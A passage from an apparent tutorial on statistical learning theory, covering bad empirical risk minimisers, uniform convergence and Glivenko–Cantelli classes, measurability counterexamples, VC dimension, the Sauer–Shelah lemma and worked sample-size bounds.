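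The mixture argument still works if the approximation error of F is zero under every distribution, even if no function in F attains the lowest risk. Define Q as before, for atomless inputs. Its Bayes risk is zero, so F contains some f with

R_Q(f) < 1/(2n).

Each training example has probability 1/(2n) under Q. An error on any one of them would make the risk under Q at least 1/(2n), so f fits all n examples. The formula for R_Q(f) also gives μ(f ≠ g) < 1/n, so the risks of f and g under P differ by less than 1/n.

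Let g again be the opposite of the Bayes classifier. Then f minimises the empirical risk, but its true risk exceeds 1 − R_B − 1/n. Its excess risk is therefore more than 1 − 2R_B − 1/n, which does not tend to zero as n grows if R_B is below 1/2. With noiseless labels and 1,000 training examples, F contains a function that makes no training errors but is wrong on more than 99.9% of new inputs.

This proof needs approximation to any accuracy, because the threshold 1/(2n) shrinks as the sample grows. If the best function in F had risk 0.01 under each of the mixtures, the proof would no longer apply once the sample had 50 examples. ERM over that class might still fail, but showing this would require a different proof.

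### Polynomials of every degree and networks of unlimited width

Polynomial classifiers have zero approximation error under every distribution on [0, 1]. By Lusin's theorem, for any classifier there is a continuous function with values between −1 and 1 that differs from the classifier with arbitrarily small probability. By Weierstrass's theorem, some polynomial stays within 1/2 of this continuous function everywhere. Wherever the continuous function equals the classifier, its value is −1 or 1, so the polynomial has the same sign as the classifier there. ERM over polynomials of every degree therefore has bad minimisers under every atomless distribution with Bayes risk below 1/2.

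For labels that switch from −1 to +1 at 0.5, we can write one down:

q(x) = (½ − x) · ((x − x₁)² − δ²) · … · ((x − xₙ)² − δ²).

The first factor has the wrong sign everywhere except at 0.5. Each of the other factors is negative only within a distance δ of its training input. If δ is small enough that these intervals neither overlap nor contain 0.5, exactly one factor reverses the sign near each training input and none does elsewhere, so q has the correct sign near the training inputs and the wrong sign at almost all other points. For 100 training inputs, q has degree 201, and with δ below 1/20,000 it is wrong on at least 99% of the interval. The polynomial x − ½ has degree 1 and is always correct. Both have zero training error, so ERM over all degrees can return either. Measurability is not a problem here, because we can compute a suitable δ from the distances between the training inputs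 and from each of them to 0.5.

The same argument applies to neural networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width, because with the usual activation functions they can also approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded region. According to lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, both methods are consistent only if the polynomial's degree or the number of hidden units grows with the sample size.

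A network of moderate size can be a bad minimiser. Mücke and Steinwart extend their two rules to networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. For n examples with d input variables, two hidden layers with 4dn and 2n units are enough. With ten variables and 1,000 examples, that is 40,000 units in one layer and 2,000 in the other. Under a condition that limits the probability of any small cube, one network of this size converges to the regression function and another converges to its negative, and both fit the data perfectly.

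An algorithm can compute either network in time proportional to d²n², so finding the bad one is feasible. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its training error, would leave the bad network unchanged if it started there, because the error is already zero. Mücke and Steinwart conclude that a proof that gradient descent minimises the training error gives no guarantee about learning unless it also establishes which minimiser gradient descent reaches.

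The mixture argument proves that bad minimisers exist, but not how often a given training method finds them. They may be rare in practice. *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime* (2020) studies linear classifiers and classifiers built on random features, including some trained on 500 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Some of the classifiers that fit the training data perfectly have very high test error, but these are extremely rare. However, *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets* (2021) describes simulations in which Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, sometimes reached zero training loss with a much larger test error than in other runs.

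### Universal approximation and consistency of every minimiser

On an uncountable domain such as [0, 1], no fixed class can both have zero approximation error under every distribution and make every empirical risk minimiser consistent. If inputs are uniform and every label is +1, any class with zero approximation error under all distributions contains, for almost every sample of n examples, a function that fits the sample but has risk above 1 − 1/n, so a minimiser that picks these functions is inconsistent. On a countable domain, the class of all functions has both properties.

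A learner can avoid this problem by letting the class grow with the sample, or by specifying which minimiser to return. If the class is fixed and every minimiser must succeed, the approximation error will be large under some distributions. Cesa-Bianchi notes that for any parametric class, including any finite class, there is a distribution with zero Bayes risk under which every function in the class has risk above a fixed positive constant.

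For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the lowest risk can be close to that of guessing. Take any million classifiers on [0, 1], choose 3,000 inputs, and label them by tossing a fair coin for each. The probability that a given classifier errs on 45% of these inputs or fewer is at most

2 exp(−2 × 3,000 × 0.05²) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷.

The probability that at least one of the million does so is therefore at most 0.61. Since this is less than 1, some labelling of the 3,000 inputs makes all million classifiers err more than 45% of the time. Under the distribution that gives these labelled inputs equal probability, the Bayes risk is zero and the approximation error of the class is above 0.45. Enlarging the class to a billion classifiers hardly helps, since the same result then holds with 4,300 inputs. ERM is consistent relative to either class, but under such a distribution the classifier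 it converges to still errs more than 45% of the time.

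## Uniform convergence, and in what sense it is necessary

ERM has bad minimisers over very large classes because some functions in those classes have an empirical risk far below their risk. For a class F and a sample of n examples, let

Gₙ = sup |R(f) − Rₙ(f)|, taken over all f in F.

The supremum, written sup, is the largest value, or the limit that the values approach from below if there is no largest. Uniform convergence under a distribution P means that for every ε > 0

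P(Gₙ > ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

### From the largest gap to the excess risk

Let fₙ be any minimiser, and let f* be a function in F with the lowest risk R_F. Then

R(fₙ) − R_F = [R(fₙ) − Rₙ(fₙ)] + [Rₙ(fₙ) − Rₙ(f*)] + [Rₙ(f*) − R(f*)]

≤ [R(fₙ) − Rₙ(fₙ)] + [Rₙ(f*) − R(f*)]

≤ 2Gₙ.

As in the argument for countable domains, the middle bracket cannot be positive because fₙ minimises the empirical risk, and each of the other two is at most the largest gap, Gₙ. If no function attains R_F, we can choose f* with risk at most R_F + η for any η > 0. The argument then gives the bound 2Gₙ + η, and since η is arbitrary, the bound 2Gₙ holds too.

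Von Luxburg and Schölkopf draw the conclusion in terms of probabilities:

P(R(fₙ) − R_F ≥ ε) ≤ P(Gₙ ≥ ε/2).

Under uniform convergence, ERM is therefore consistent relative to F, no matter how it breaks ties. The factor of two cannot be improved. Suppose F contains two classifiers with risks 0.1 and 0.3, and each errs on 20% of the sample. The largest gap between empirical and true risk is 0.1, but ERM may return the worse classifier, whose excess risk is 0.2.

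The two brackets in the second line need different assumptions. The last one involves f*, which does not depend on the sample, so it tends to zero by the law of large numbers. The first needs a bound over the whole class, but only in one direction, because the danger is that ERM picks a function whose risk is much higher than its empirical risk. ERM is therefore consistent whenever sup (R(f) − Rₙ(f)) tends to zero, which is called one-sided uniform convergence.

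For the class of all measurable functions on [0, 1], the bound is useless when the input distribution has no atoms, because the memorising functions keep Gₙ at 1/2 or more for every n. The bound on the excess risk is then at least 1, and no classifier's excess risk can exceed 1 anyway. This does not prove that ERM fails, since for that we would need uniform convergence to be necessary for ERM to succeed, as well as sufficient.

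### A function that beats all the others

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state a theorem, which they credit to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, that uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent relative to F. Vapnik knew that necessity fails in some cases, and *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) describes such cases. For example, we can add to any class, however rich, one function whose loss is lower than that of every other function on every example. ERM then always returns the added function.

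For instance, suppose a firm has to sort parcels into two groups. It can pay a contractor 1 euro per parcel or run any measurable classifier, which costs 2 euros per parcel plus 1 euro for each error. The firm's loss is what it pays. The contractor is cheaper on every parcel, so ERM always chooses the contractor, which is also the best choice for future parcels. Yet if inputs are atomless and labels noiseless, some classifier memorises the sample and mislabels all other parcels, so it costs 2 euros per parcel on the sample and 3 euros on new parcels. The largest gap between average loss on the sample and expected loss therefore stays at 1 euro or more for every n.

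This cannot happen with 0-1 loss over a class that shatters the sample. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, such a class always contains functions that make no errors on the sample, and no other function can have lower empirical risk.

To exclude cases like the contractor, Vapnik introduced strict consistency. For any number c, remove from F all functions with risk below c. ERM is strictly consistent if, for every c that leaves some functions in the class, the lowest empirical risk among those functions converges in probability to their lowest risk:

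inf {Rₙ(f) : R(f) ≥ c} → inf {R(f) : R(f) ≥ c}.

The parcel problem fails this test at c = 2.5. With the contractor excluded, every remaining classifier has an expected cost of at least 2.5 euros, but some cost only 2 euros per parcel on the sample.

Vapnik proved that, under any given distribution, ERM is strictly consistent if and only if one-sided uniform convergence holds. Strict consistency means that, for every c, the lowest empirical risk among the functions with risk at least c converges to the lowest risk among them. When the loss is bounded, it is easy to show that one-sided uniform convergence is sufficient. It ensures that no function's empirical risk is below its risk by more than a vanishing amount, so the lowest empirical risk among these functions cannot stay below their lowest risk. It cannot stay above it either, because the law of large numbers applies to any single function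 whose risk is close to the lowest.

Suppose that one-sided uniform convergence fails. Then for some ε > 0, the probability that some function has R(f) − Rₙ(f) > ε does not tend to zero. Divide the range of possible risks into finitely many bands of width ε/2. For at least one band, the probability that such a function has its risk in that band does not tend to zero. Let c be the lower end of that band. When such a function exists, its risk is at most c + ε/2, so its empirical risk is below c − ε/2. The infimum of the empirical risk over functions with R(f) ≥ c is then also below c − ε/2, while the infimum of their true risk is at least c. Since the probability of this gap does not tend to zero, strict consistency fails at this c.

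### Finite subsets of the interval

Even with 0-1 loss, ERM can be consistent without uniform convergence. One example is Hanneke and Xu's class of classifiers that output +1 only on a finite set, with inputs uniform on [0, 1], because all its members then have the same risk. The table gives the exact gaps for this class under two distributions of labels, and for the class with the function that always outputs +1 added. The figures hold for every n, with probability one.

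| Class | Labels | Lowest risk | Largest gap in either direction | Largest value of risk minus empirical risk | Excess risk of the worst minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite sets | All −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finite sets | +1 with probability 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Finite sets and the constant +1 | All +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the function that outputs +1 on exactly the training inputs errs on the whole sample but almost nowhere else. Its empirical risk exceeds its true risk by 1, which is harmless because ERM never returns a function with such a high empirical risk. Uniform convergence fails even though every minimiser has risk 0, so the theorem in von Luxburg and Schölkopf is false as stated. Vapnik's theorem is unaffected, because one-sided uniform convergence holds.

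With noisy labels, even one-sided uniform convergence fails. Some function in the class fits every noisy label, so the minimisers have empirical risk 0 but risk 0.3. ERM still returns a function with the lowest risk in the class, but its training error underestimates that risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that some authors call a rule consistent only if its empirical risk also approaches its risk. By that definition, ERM is consistent in the first row but not in the second.

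In the third row, ERM succeeds if it breaks ties in favour of the constant and can fail otherwise. The largest gap in either direction is 1 in both the first and third rows, so the size of this gap cannot distinguish a class on which every minimiser succeeds from one on which some minimiser is always wrong.

### The objection to strict consistency

It makes no difference which of the finite sets the learner picks, so a defender of strict consistency could call them trivial too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also give a problem in which the choice matters. The learner picks a point h in an infinite-dimensional ball, meaning an infinite sequence of coordinates whose squares sum to at most 1. Each example is a point x in the same ball together with a selection of coordinates. The loss is the distance between h and x over the selected coordinates, plus a quarter of the squared length of h.

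Suppose that x is always the origin and that a separate fair coin flip determines whether each example includes each coordinate. A given coordinate is missing from all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Since there are infinitely many coordinates, with probability one at least one is missing from every example. Let h equal t in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Its empirical risk is t²/4, but its risk is t/2 + t²/4. For t = 1 the gap is 1/2, however large the sample. For t = 0.2 the empirical risk is 0.01 and the risk is 0.11, so strict consistency fails at c = 0.1.

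ERM nevertheless succeeds on this problem under every distribution. The squared length makes the empirical risk so strongly curved that it has a single minimiser, and replacing one example moves that minimiser by at most a constant divided by n. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this stability to derive a bound on the expected excess risk. Here the bound is 18/n, so the expected excess risk is at most 0.01 with 1,800 examples. Without the squared length, ERM can fail. The best h depends on the unknown distribution of x, so no single h beats all the others.

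The objection seems right. Vapnik's theorem is correct, but strict consistency imposes requirements on functions that ERM would never return, and a learner doesn't need those requirements to be met. For 0-1 loss, uniform convergence is still necessary if a single guarantee must hold for all distributions.

### One distribution, each distribution, all distributions at once

In 1933 Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved uniform convergence for the class of half-lines, which shows that the observed distribution of a random number approaches the true one everywhere at the same time. Classes with uniform convergence are named after them. Caramanis (2000), in *Uniform Glivenko–Cantelli Classes*, distinguishes three versions of the property. A class is Glivenko–Cantelli for P if Gₙ tends to zero under P. It is universal Glivenko–Cantelli if this holds for each distribution, at a speed that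 may depend on the distribution. It is uniform Glivenko–Cantelli if one sample size works for all distributions, so that for every ε > 0

sup P(Gₙ > ε) → 0, taken over all distributions P.

These definitions usually concern how often a function outputs +1, without using labels. If every label is −1, the function errs exactly when it outputs +1, so the gap between the true and empirical frequencies of +1 is a special case of the gap between risk and empirical risk. Conversely, we can control the gap between risk and empirical risk by applying uniform convergence separately to the inputs labelled +1 and those labelled −1, then adding the results. The universal and uniform versions are therefore equivalent for either gap.

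The class of finite subsets of the natural numbers shows that the last two versions differ. On a countable domain, the empirical distribution converges to the true one over all sets at once, so this class, and even the class of all subsets, is universal Glivenko–Cantelli. But it is not uniform Glivenko–Cantelli. Given a sample size n, take the uniform distribution on the numbers from 1 to N, where N is much larger than n. The set of sampled numbers has empirical frequency 1 but probability at most n/N. With 1,000 examples and N equal to a million, the gap is at least 0.999. A larger sample can shrink the gap for this N, but no sample size is large enough for every N.

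The textbook claim that learnability requires uniform convergence is true for classifiers in the distribution-free sense. Under suitable measurability conditions, a class of classifiers is distribution-free learnable if and only if it is uniform Glivenko–Cantelli, and both properties are equivalent to finite VC dimension.

The claim needs a further condition to hold for each distribution separately. Without it, the class of finite subsets of [0, 1] is a counterexample, because every minimiser over that class is consistent relative to the class under every distribution, yet uniform convergence fails whenever the distribution has an atomless part. The minimisers are consistent because the argument for countable domains applies on the atoms of the distribution. Outside the atoms, every function in the class outputs −1 with probability one, so the choice of function does not affect the risk there.

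### Universal Glivenko–Cantelli classes

Van Handel characterises the universal Glivenko–Cantelli classes under two regularity conditions, in addition to boundedness, which always holds for classifiers. First, the input space must be standard, meaning it has the same measurable structure as a complete metric space with a countable dense subset. Countable sets, intervals and finite-dimensional spaces qualify. Second, F must be separable, which for classifiers means that F has a countable subclass that can match any function in F on any finite set of inputs. The class of polynomial classifiers is separable because those with rational coefficients form such a subclass. The class of indicator functions of finite subsets of [0, 1] is not separable, because a countable collection of finite sets covers only countably many inputs.

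Under these conditions, van Handel proves that the following are equivalent:

1. F is universal Glivenko–Cantelli.
2. For every distribution of inputs and every ε > 0, there are finitely many pairs of functions, a lower and an upper one whose means differ by at most ε, such that every function in F lies between the two members of some pair.
3. For every distribution of inputs and every ε > 0, F contains finitely many functions such that every function in F disagrees with one of them with probability at most ε.
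4. F contains no Boolean σ-independent sequence, which is a sequence f₁, f₂, … such that every infinite sequence of labels occurs as f₁(x), f₂(x), … for some input x.

The proof that the second condition implies the first uses only the ordinary law of large numbers. If f lies between a lower function g and an upper function h, then the average of f on the sample is at most that of h, and the mean of f is at least that of g. The average of f can therefore exceed its mean by little more than ε once the average of h is close to its mean. The same reasoning bounds the gap in the other direction. Since there are only finitely many pairs, their averages are all close to their means once the sample is large. Van Handel's main contribution is the converse, which implies that averages over these classes converge uniformly to their long-run limits even when the examples are dependent, as long as they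 form a stationary sequence.

The fourth condition always holds on a countable domain, because violating it would require a different input for each infinite sequence of labels, and there are uncountably many such sequences.

The fourth condition also shows when uniform convergence is necessary for ERM. If F contains a Boolean σ-independent sequence, there is a distribution under which f₁(X), f₂(X), … behave like independent fair coin tosses. Van Handel uses distributions of this kind to prove that uniform convergence fails, but they also make ERM fail. Let the correct label be f₁(X), so that the lowest risk in F is zero. Each other function in the sequence matches all n labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Because there are infinitely many such functions, with probability one some of them fit the sample perfectly, even though each has risk 1/2. In the earlier example, 400 examples were enough to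 make the thousand useless bits harmless, but no sample is large enough when there are infinitely many.

So for a separable class of classifiers on a standard space, every minimiser is consistent relative to the class under every distribution if and only if the class is universal Glivenko–Cantelli. Hanneke and Xu leave open which classes every ERM rule can learn, and this result answers that question for separable classes on standard spaces. The universal Glivenko–Cantelli property also appears in current work on learning rates. For example, *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) has lemmas specifically for such classes.

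Tie-breaking matters here as well, because a learner who returns the first function in the sequence that fits the sample always returns f₁ and makes no errors. As an alternative to ERM, the learner could also minimise an estimate of the risk other than the empirical average, which *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli* (2025) suggests. The paper studies inputs that are infinite strings of bits, and estimators that must be accurate for the means of all the bits at once. Even where empirical averages fail, such an estimator exists for a collection of distributions if countably many vectors of means are enough to approximate all the possible ones.

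### Talagrand's criterion for one distribution

*Necessary and sufficient conditions for the uniform convergence of empirical means* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1981) shows that, for a single distribution, uniform convergence holds if and only if the expected entropy divided by the sample size n tends to zero at every level of accuracy. Entropy here means the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class on the sample to that accuracy.

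Michel Talagrand showed in 1987 that a class F fails to be Glivenko–Cantelli for a distribution μ of inputs exactly when there is a set A of positive probability such that μ has no atoms in A and, for every n, F shatters almost every n-tuple of inputs from A. Pestov (2010), in *A note on sample complexity of learning binary output neural networks*, calls such a set a witness of irregularity. Pestov's statement does not mention atoms, but it is equivalent if a tuple with a repeated input does not count as shattered. Caramanis states the condition on atoms and adds a measurability condition.

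When A is the whole domain, we can see why uniform convergence fails by drawing two independent samples of size n. With probability one, F shatters the two samples together, so some function in F outputs +1 on all of the first sample and −1 on all of the second. Its frequency of +1 is 1 in the first sample and 0 in the second, so its true probability of +1 differs from at least one of these frequencies by at least 1/2. The largest gap between frequency and probability over F is therefore at least 1/2 on at least one of the samples. Since the samples have the same distribution, a single sample has a gap this large with probability at least 1/2, whatever n is.

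Talagrand's condition is much stronger than infinite VC dimension, which requires only one shattered set of each size. Consider the class of classifiers on [0, 1] that output +1 on a finite set of rational numbers and −1 elsewhere. This class shatters every finite set of rationals, so its VC dimension is infinite. But no set that includes an irrational number is shattered, and the rationals have probability zero under every atomless distribution. No distribution has a witness of irregularity, so the class is universal Glivenko–Cantelli. If we allow irrational numbers in the finite sets, the whole interval becomes a witness under the uniform distribution.

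Pestov applies the criterion to Eduardo Sontag's small neural network, which has one real input x, two hidden units and a single adjustable weight w. Its output depends only on whether cos(wx) is positive. Sontag proved that the network shatters every rationally independent tuple of inputs, meaning one where a linear combination of the inputs and 1 with rational coefficients equals zero only if every coefficient is zero. Under an atomless distribution, almost every tuple is rationally independent. Pestov concludes that the network is Glivenko–Cantelli for a distribution if and only if the distribution consists entirely of atoms.

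ERM over this one-weight class also has bad minimisers. If inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and some fixed weight generates the labels, then for almost every sample, arbitrarily large weights reproduce all the labels. But with a very large weight, the output alternates so rapidly that it agrees with the correct label on only about half of the interval. The empirical risk is then 0, while the risk is close to 1/2.

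### Measurability

The largest gap is a supremum over possibly uncountably many functions, so it may not be a measurable function of the sample. The probability that it exceeds ε may then be undefined. Authors can instead define convergence using outer probability, which is the smallest probability of any measurable event that contains the one in question, but some of the theorems then become false.

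One counterexample assumes the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the natural numbers but smaller than the real numbers. We can then order the points of [0, 1], in a way unrelated to their size, so that each point has only countably many predecessors. We define I(x) as the set containing x and its predecessors, and F as the class of classifiers that output +1 on one of these sets and −1 elsewhere. One of any two such sets contains the other, so F cannot shatter a pair of inputs and its VC dimension is 1. If we draw a sample from the uniform distribution and x is the sampled point that comes last in the ordering, then I(x) contains the whole sample but is countable, so its frequency in the sample is 1 and its probability is 0. Uniform convergence therefore fails, as Caramanis shows for a general set ordered in this way.

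Adding the constant function +1 leaves the VC dimension at 1 but makes ERM fail. If every label is +1, the classifier based on I(x) fits the sample but has risk 1. *2 Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (2015) also assumes the continuum hypothesis and proves that an ERM rule can fail badly over a class of VC dimension 1 when inputs are uniform. The paper traces the problem to the standard proof that finite VC dimension is sufficient. That proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample and needs certain sets of pairs of samples to be measurable.

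In the ordered interval, measurability already fails when each sample has one point, because the set of pairs (x, y) in which x comes before y is not measurable. For any fixed y, the probability that x comes before it is 0, because y has only countably many predecessors. For any fixed x, the probability that y comes after it is 1. If the set were measurable, averaging these probabilities over y or over x would give the same result, but the average over y is 0 and the average over x is 1.

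Counterexamples of this kind do not need the continuum hypothesis. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) uses only the standard axioms of set theory to construct a class of VC dimension 1 on [0, 1] and a rule that fits every sample from the class but does not learn it in the PAC sense. Every set in the class is Borel, so each classifier is measurable, and the measurability condition therefore has to concern the class as a whole.

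Caramanis uses a condition called image admissible Suslin. Roughly, it requires that we can index the functions in F by a parameter, such as a list of real numbers, from a well-behaved space, so that f(x) is a measurable function of the parameter and x together. For classes of sets that satisfy it, finite VC dimension is equivalent to the uniform Glivenko–Cantelli property. Polynomial classifiers and neural networks with the usual activation functions satisfy it, with their coefficients or weights as the parameter. *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (2011) observes that arguably every class that arises in the theory or practice of learning is measurable in a strong enough sense, so authors often omit the condition.

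The class of finite subsets of [0, 1] also satisfies the condition, with each set parameterised by the list of its points. A failure of measurability therefore does not explain why ERM succeeds on this class without uniform convergence. The class lacks only separability, the other condition in van Handel's theorem.

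## Shattering, VC dimension and distribution-free learnability

Uniform convergence can hold for a class under one distribution and fail under another. A learner who does not know the distribution needs a property of the class alone that guarantees uniform convergence under every distribution. The simplest such property is that the class is finite.

### Finite classes

Suppose F contains M classifiers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap between risk and empirical risk reaches ε for any one of them with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. For the M gaps it gives

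P(Gₙ ≥ ε) ≤ 2M exp(−2nε²),

and the right-hand side is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

With a million classifiers, 3,501 examples are enough to ensure with 95% confidence that every classifier's empirical risk is within 0.05 of its true risk. The excess risk of a minimiser is at most twice the largest such gap, so ERM then comes within 0.1 of the lowest risk in the class. Coming within 0.05 takes four times as many examples, about 14,000. The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the class size, so a billion classifiers need just 4,883 for the same 0.05 gap and 95% confidence.

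In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that this bound also applies in practice to classes with real-valued parameters, because a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. A class with one 64-bit parameter has at most 2⁶⁴ members, so about 9,600 examples are enough for the same gap and confidence. Using 128-bit numbers would nearly double this figure, even though the extra digits hardly change most classifiers. For exact real numbers, the bound is infinite.

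The union bound is loose here because it counts each function's probability of failure separately. Consider the threshold classifiers on the real line, which output +1 when x < a and −1 otherwise, and suppose that some threshold a* generates the labels. A threshold that fits the sample can have risk above ε only if no training input falls in the shortest interval of probability at least ε just to the left of a*, or none falls in the corresponding interval to the right. Each of these events has probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ exp(−εn), so the probability that either occurs is at most 2 exp(−εn). For ε = δ = 0.05, 74 examples therefore suffice for every minimiser over this infinite class to have risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

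### Counting labellings instead of functions

Two thresholds that fall between the same neighbouring training inputs make the same errors on the sample, so thresholds realise only n + 1 labellings of n distinct inputs. The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of labellings that F realises on any n inputs. For intervals, which output +1 between two endpoints and −1 elsewhere, Π(n) = n(n + 1)/2 + 1, which gives 56 of the 1,024 possible labellings of ten inputs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis give the open subsets of [0, 1] as a class for which Π(n) = 2ⁿ, the largest possible value.

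It would be convenient to replace M by Π(n) in the union bound, but functions that agree on the sample can still have different risks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis remove the risk from the problem with a second, imaginary sample of n examples, which later authors call a ghost sample. Let R′ₙ(f) be the empirical risk of f on the ghost sample. If n ≥ 2/ε², then

P(Gₙ > ε) ≤ 2 P(sup |Rₙ(f) − R′ₙ(f)| ≥ ε/2).

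To see why, suppose some function f has a gap greater than ε on the first sample. We can choose f using only the first sample, so f is fixed before we draw the ghost sample. By Chebyshev's inequality, the empirical risk of f on the ghost sample is within ε/2 of its risk with probability at least 1/2. When this happens, the empirical risks of f on the two samples differ by at least ε/2.

The next step uses the symmetry between the samples by pooling all 2n examples and dividing them at random into two halves. This is equivalent to drawing two samples, because the examples are independent and come from the same distribution. Once the 2n examples are fixed, the division is the only remaining source of randomness, and all that matters about a function is its pattern of errors on these examples. There are at most Π(2n) such patterns.

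For a single pattern, the error rates in the two halves differ by ε/2 or more only if the rate in the first half is at least ε/4 away from the rate in all 2n examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis omit the calculation of this probability. Hoeffding's inequality, which also holds for draws without replacement, bounds it by 2 exp(−nε²/8). A union bound over the patterns and the factor of 2 from the ghost sample then give

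P(Gₙ > ε) ≤ 4 Π(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf print a smaller bound, 2 Π(2n) exp(−nε²/4), but the steps they list lead to the constants above.

The right-hand side does not depend on the distribution. Under measurability conditions, uniform convergence therefore holds at the same rate for all distributions whenever the growth function increases slowly enough that its product with the exponential factor tends to zero.

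### VC dimensions of some common classes

A growth function can be difficult to compute exactly. The VC dimension d, the size of the largest set that F shatters, is often easier to find. Proving that d has a given value requires showing that F shatters some set of that size and that it shatters no larger set.

| Class | VC dimension | Why no larger set works |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in one direction | 1 | Of two inputs, the right one cannot be +1 if the left one is −1 |
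| Intervals | 2 | Three inputs cannot have the labels +1, −1, +1 |
| Unions of at most k intervals | 2k | Alternating labels on 2k + 1 inputs, starting with +1, need k + 1 intervals |
| Half-planes | 3 | See the next paragraph |
| Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes | 4 | A rectangle around a leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest point contains any fifth point |
| All functions on an infinite domain | infinite | Every finite set is shattered |

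Half-planes shatter the corners of a triangle, because a line can cut off any one corner from the other two. They cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three, any half-plane that contains those three also contains the fourth. Otherwise the points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. A half-plane that contains both ends of one diagonal contains the crossing point, so its complement cannot contain both ends of the other diagonal.

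A solved exercise in *Seminar* (2025), from a course on statistical machine learning, extends this result to linear classifiers with p input variables, whose VC dimension is p + 1. For the upper bound, appending the number 1 to each of p + 2 inputs gives p + 2 vectors in p + 1 dimensions, so one is a linear combination of the others. If each of the others is labelled with the sign of its coefficient, any linear classifier that gets these labels right must output +1 on the remaining input, so no linear classifier realises the labelling that has −1 there.

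One shattered set of size d is enough for the VC dimension to be at least d. Half-planes do not shatter three points on a line, since they cannot separate the middle point from the two outer ones, but their VC dimension is still 3. The VC dimension is therefore a worst-case measure, and it may be far too pessimistic if the distribution never produces the sets that the class shatters.

A finite class of M classifiers has VC dimension at most log₂ M, because shattering d inputs requires 2ᵈ different functions. The VC dimension can be much smaller than this bound; for example, a class of a million thresholds has VC dimension 1. The class of convex polygons with any number of corners has infinite VC dimension, even though the shapes are simple. It shatters every finite set of points on a circle, because the polygon whose corners are the points labelled +1 excludes all the others.

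### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

A class of VC dimension d fails to realise at least one labelling of every set of d + 1 inputs. On larger sets, these missing labellings reduce the total drastically. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, for every n,

Π(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. For n ≥ d ≥ 1, the sum is at most (en/d)ᵈ. The number of labellings therefore doubles with every added input up to n = d, and afterwards grows no faster than a polynomial of degree d.

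The proof in *Understanding Machine Learning* shows the stronger result that, on any n inputs, F realises at most as many labellings as there are subsets of those inputs that it shatters, counting the empty set. This is immediate for one input, because F realises two labellings only if it shatters that input.

For a larger set, we set one input x aside. Let A be the set of labellings that F realises on the remaining inputs, and let B be the set of those labellings that F can combine with either label at x. Each labelling in B extends to two labellings of the full set, and every other labelling in A extends to one, so F realises |A| + |B| labellings of the full set. We assume by induction that the claim holds for the remaining inputs. Then A shatters at least |A| subsets, none of which contains x. Similarly, B shatters at least |B| subsets, and F still shatters each of these after we add x,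 because F combines every labelling in B with both labels at x. F therefore shatters at least |A| + |B| subsets.

F shatters no subset with more than d elements, so counting the subsets with at most d elements gives the lemma. Intervals attain the bound on three inputs, with 7 labellings and 7 shattered subsets. On the corners of a square, the lemma allows at most 15 of the 16 labellings, and half-planes realise 14, all except the two that separate the diagonals.

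Norbert Sauer proved the lemma in answer to a question from Paul Erdős, and Saharon Shelah and Micha Perles proved it for use in mathematical logic. The 1971 paper by Vapnik and Chervonenkis has a slightly weaker version, with exponent d + 1 instead of d. Both versions show that a growth function either equals 2ⁿ for every n or is at most polynomial, so it cannot grow like 2 to the power √n, for example.

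### A sample-size calculation

With the lemma, the bound for a class of VC dimension d becomes

P(Gₙ > ε) ≤ 4 (2en/d)ᵈ exp(−nε²/8).

Take half-planes, so d = 3, and again ask for a gap of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. We need

n × 0.05²/8 ≥ ln(4/0.05) + 3 ln(2en/3).

At n = 133,000 the left-hand side is 41.563 and the right-hand side is 41.560, so about 133,000 examples suffice, whatever the distribution of inputs and labels. This is 38 times the number needed for a million fixed classifiers. Most of the increase comes from the ghost-sample argument, which replaces the exponent 2nε² with nε²/8, which is 16 times smaller.

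Kloft (2013) uses a different approach in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Learning Theory*. He first shows that the largest gap stays close to its expected value, because changing one example changes the gap by at most 1/n, and then bounds that expected value. For half-planes, his bound also gives a sample size of about 133,000.

The calculation breaks down if Π(n) stays at 2ⁿ. The bound is then

4 × 2²ⁿ exp(−nε²/8) = 4 exp(n(2 ln 2 − ε²/8)).

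Since 2 ln 2 is about 1.39 and ε²/8 is at most 0.125, the exponent is positive and increases with n. With 133,000 examples and ε = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 10⁻¹⁸, but the number of labellings is about 10⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰. The bound exceeds 1 at every sample size, so it gives no information about the probability.

A finite VC dimension can cause the same problem when the sample is too small. For d = 1,000, the bound requires about 39 million examples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf note, an uninformative upper bound does not prove that uniform convergence fails. Proving that requires a separate argument, which the no-free-lunch theorem provides.

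### One parameter and infinite capacity

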